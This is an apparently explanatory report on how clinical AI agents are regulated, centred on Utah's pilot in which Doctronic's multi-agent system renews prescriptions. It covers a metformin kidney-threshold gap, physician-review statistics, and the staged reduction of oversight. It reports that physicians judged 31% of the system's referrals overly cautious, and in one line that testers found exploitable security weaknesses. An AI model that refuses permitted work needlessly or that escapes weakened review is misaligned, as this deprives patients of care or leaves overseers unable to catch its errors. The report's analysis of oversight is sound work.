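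Software that warns a doctor about metformin and shows the label's rule beside the eGFR and its date seems to fit these criteria well. A recommendation from five agents that debated the case is harder to review, because the agents may have agreed for incompatible reasons. If an agent places the order itself, no professional reviews it first, so the exclusion wouldn't cover that agent. Software for patients generally counts as a device too.

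The fourth criterion concerns what the software enables a doctor to do, so meeting it doesn't ensure that a busy doctor will do it. Gonzalez and Newberger also point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician who works for an AI health company, says in the Los Angeles Times that the most autonomous clinical AI is, in practice, the least regulated. Tools that advise patients without a doctor presumably remain under full FDA oversight, but the agency hasn't yet acted on them.

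### Four questions from the American Medical Association

On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. It binds nobody. According to Kallur, a co-author of a summary in the *National Law Review*, its main principle is that an agent should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it only while it performs well. The framework has four questions, which a hospital could apply to an agent that orders diabetes drugs:

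| Question | For the diabetes agent |
|---|---|
| What clinical function does the AI perform? | It proposes and orders drugs for adults with type 2 diabetes in outpatient clinics |
| What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails? | Tests on the hospital's own patients, including some near each kidney threshold; a failure could cause lactic acidosis |
| What may it do, and under what conditions? | It may order drugs that the rules allow, and it may request an exception but not grant one |
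| Who is responsible for the risks and outcomes? | Named people for the rule, the software, the data and each exception |

The AMA wants providers to revisit the second and third questions regularly, because an agent's authority may need to change when its performance or the technology changes. Replacing the underlying model would be an obvious time to do so.

For the fourth question, the framework assigns responsibility according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risk and ability to prevent harm. By that test, a committee that approved a wrong threshold would be responsible for the threshold, and a vendor would be responsible for a program that misread a correct one. A doctor who lifted the block would be responsible for the exception, provided that the software had shown them the right facts. Holding the doctor responsible for the whole chain of events because they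 clicked last would be unfair and would not fix the threshold.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a much less supervised arrangement. On 6 January 2026 it announced a pilot in which Doctronic's multi-agent system renews prescriptions. A state law lets officials suspend particular rules for a limited time so that companies can try AI products. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Though titled a draft, it carries signatures from October 2025.

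A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, and then asks about symptoms, side effects, allergies and other drugs. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician.

The agreement sets out three phases. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of decisions each month.

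Some of the system's limits are fixed, while others depend on the model:

| Question | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Is the drug allowed? | A list of 192 drugs, with no controlled substances |
| May the system start a drug or change a dose? | Never |
| How long can a renewal last? | 30, 60 or 90 days |
| When must the patient see a clinician? | A set number of renewals for each drug |
| Does Surescripts show a newer prescription with a different dose? | If so, the case must go to a physician |
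| Is the drug still working, and are the symptoms side effects? | The model |
| Has the patient had the right blood tests? | The patient's answers, as the model interprets them |
| Is the case too complex? | The model's assessment, against preset thresholds |

Metformin is on the list of allowed drugs. Suppose the diabetes patient has taken it for years, but their eGFR has recently fallen to 27, which makes it contraindicated. The label matches and the dose hasn't changed, so the request passes every fixed limit. Surescripts doesn't reliably hold laboratory results, and a patient who had a blood test but never learned the result can truthfully answer that their tests are up to date. The system may then renew the drug, because the contraindication on the drug's label never becomes active if the eGFR result isn't in the patient state.

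State officials know about this gap. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave creatinine tests for patients on metformin as an example of what a full health record would add. But the memo defends the pilot partly on the ground that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with metformin being on the list.

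The memo discusses requiring access to the patient's record or a free video visit for renewal, but recommends that Doctronic only encourage patients to accept one of these and record the reason if they decline both. A strict requirement would shut out many people who have trouble getting care, since an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Utah pharmacists can also already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, from the pharmacy's own records. According to the memo, this comparison is imperfect because pharmacists talk to patients face to face and missing records matter most in long-term illness.

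For a few drugs, the office did propose fixed requirements. It wanted to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. It also wanted current laboratory values on file before the system could renew the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. It proposed no such requirement for metformin, although a rule requiring a recent eGFR would be just as easy to write and would affect only the patients who take it.

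### What the first results show

The state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to physicians. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the rest. After a second physician reviewed those, 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one physician.

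Out of every 100 requests, then, six or seven would be renewals that the first physician wouldn't have approved without changes, and about two would be renewals that neither physician would have. In the later phases, such renewals would go to the pharmacy before anyone reviewed them. The physicians also judged 31% of the system's referrals overly cautious, or about nine in every 100 requests, which is a modest burden compared with medication alerts.

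These figures probably make the system look better than it is. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal using information the AI had gathered. They also knew what the AI had recommended, which may have influenced them. In a better test, physicians would decide some cases with access to the full record and without seeing the recommendation. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and an outside evaluation has begun.

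The review periods are also too short to establish that serious errors are rare. If physicians found none among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, the value of p at which (1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05. And 250 patients spread evenly over 192 drugs would be little more than one patient per drug, so a fault specific to metformin could easily stay hidden. (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a review of 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stronger test, but the agreement doesn't require it.)

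Monthly sampling is even weaker. If physicians review a random 5% of renewals, the system would have to make the same mistake 14 times before they had an even chance of seeing it once, whereas a fixed check on the eGFR would stop the mistake the first time.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that state officials welcome the caution for now and aren't in a hurry to reduce it. If the company does retune the system, the earlier figures on physicians' agreement with it will describe a version no longer in use, so physicians should go back to reviewing renewals before the pharmacy receives them.

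### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme, which they had learned of only after it went live. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and contraindications, and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

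The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The system would have to prove consistently safe before physicians could review renewals soon after they were issued instead of approving them first, and later check only a random sample. This was a good answer to the request for immediate suspension, but it doesn't settle the deeper disagreement, because the board holds that every refill needs a clinician's judgement and most refills wouldn't get it under random sampling.

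The case for the pilot rests mainly on access. Published estimates link failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. The service costs $4 per renewal, works at any hour and checks for drug interactions each time. The evidence doesn't support Oskowitz's claim that it is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". Before launch, the company cited its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still safe.

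Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* summarises objections that Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh raised in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Patients also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or complicated schedules, which automatic renewal does not solve. The article describes the system as autonomous after the first 250 renewals. The system would then issue renewals without prior approval, but under the agreement physicians would still check each decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients.

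Their legal objection is that a state can't waive federal law. If the software is a medical device, the FDA would normally have to authorise it first. Under federal law, only a prescriber can authorise refills, and a prescriber is defined as a practitioner licensed by law, which Gerke takes to mean a human. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe under certain conditions, which suggests that its sponsors don't think current law allows it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. The legal question remains open, and for now Utah's agreement sets most of the practical limits.

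Outside testers found security weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but state officials concluded that the safeguards greatly limit the danger to ordinary patients.

### A name on the prescription

The record of the bodybuilder's exception names the person who made the decision. Utah, by contrast, promises in its agreement not to take licensing action against a clinician who has no contact with the patient and is involved in a renewal only as its named prescriber. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never saw the case.

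Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the state's slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Even so, Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear on the company's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget.

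Under the AMA's test, most of the responsibility would fall on Doctronic, which controls the model and can see its errors. The state would share some of it, because its officials approved the drug list and chose not to require laboratory results for metformin. The named prescriber has almost no control over the decision, so naming one gives patients little protection.

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians approving every renewal. The initial 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), published on 4 November, reports that the state had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from the list.

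Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots in Utah, announced on 5 October. August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health will issue first prescriptions for acne. Nolla's system is limited to eight creams and other topical treatments, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

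The newer agreements correct some of the earlier faults. Nolla met with the licensing board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, so an official can look at the errors before deciding whether physicians can stop checking each case in advance.
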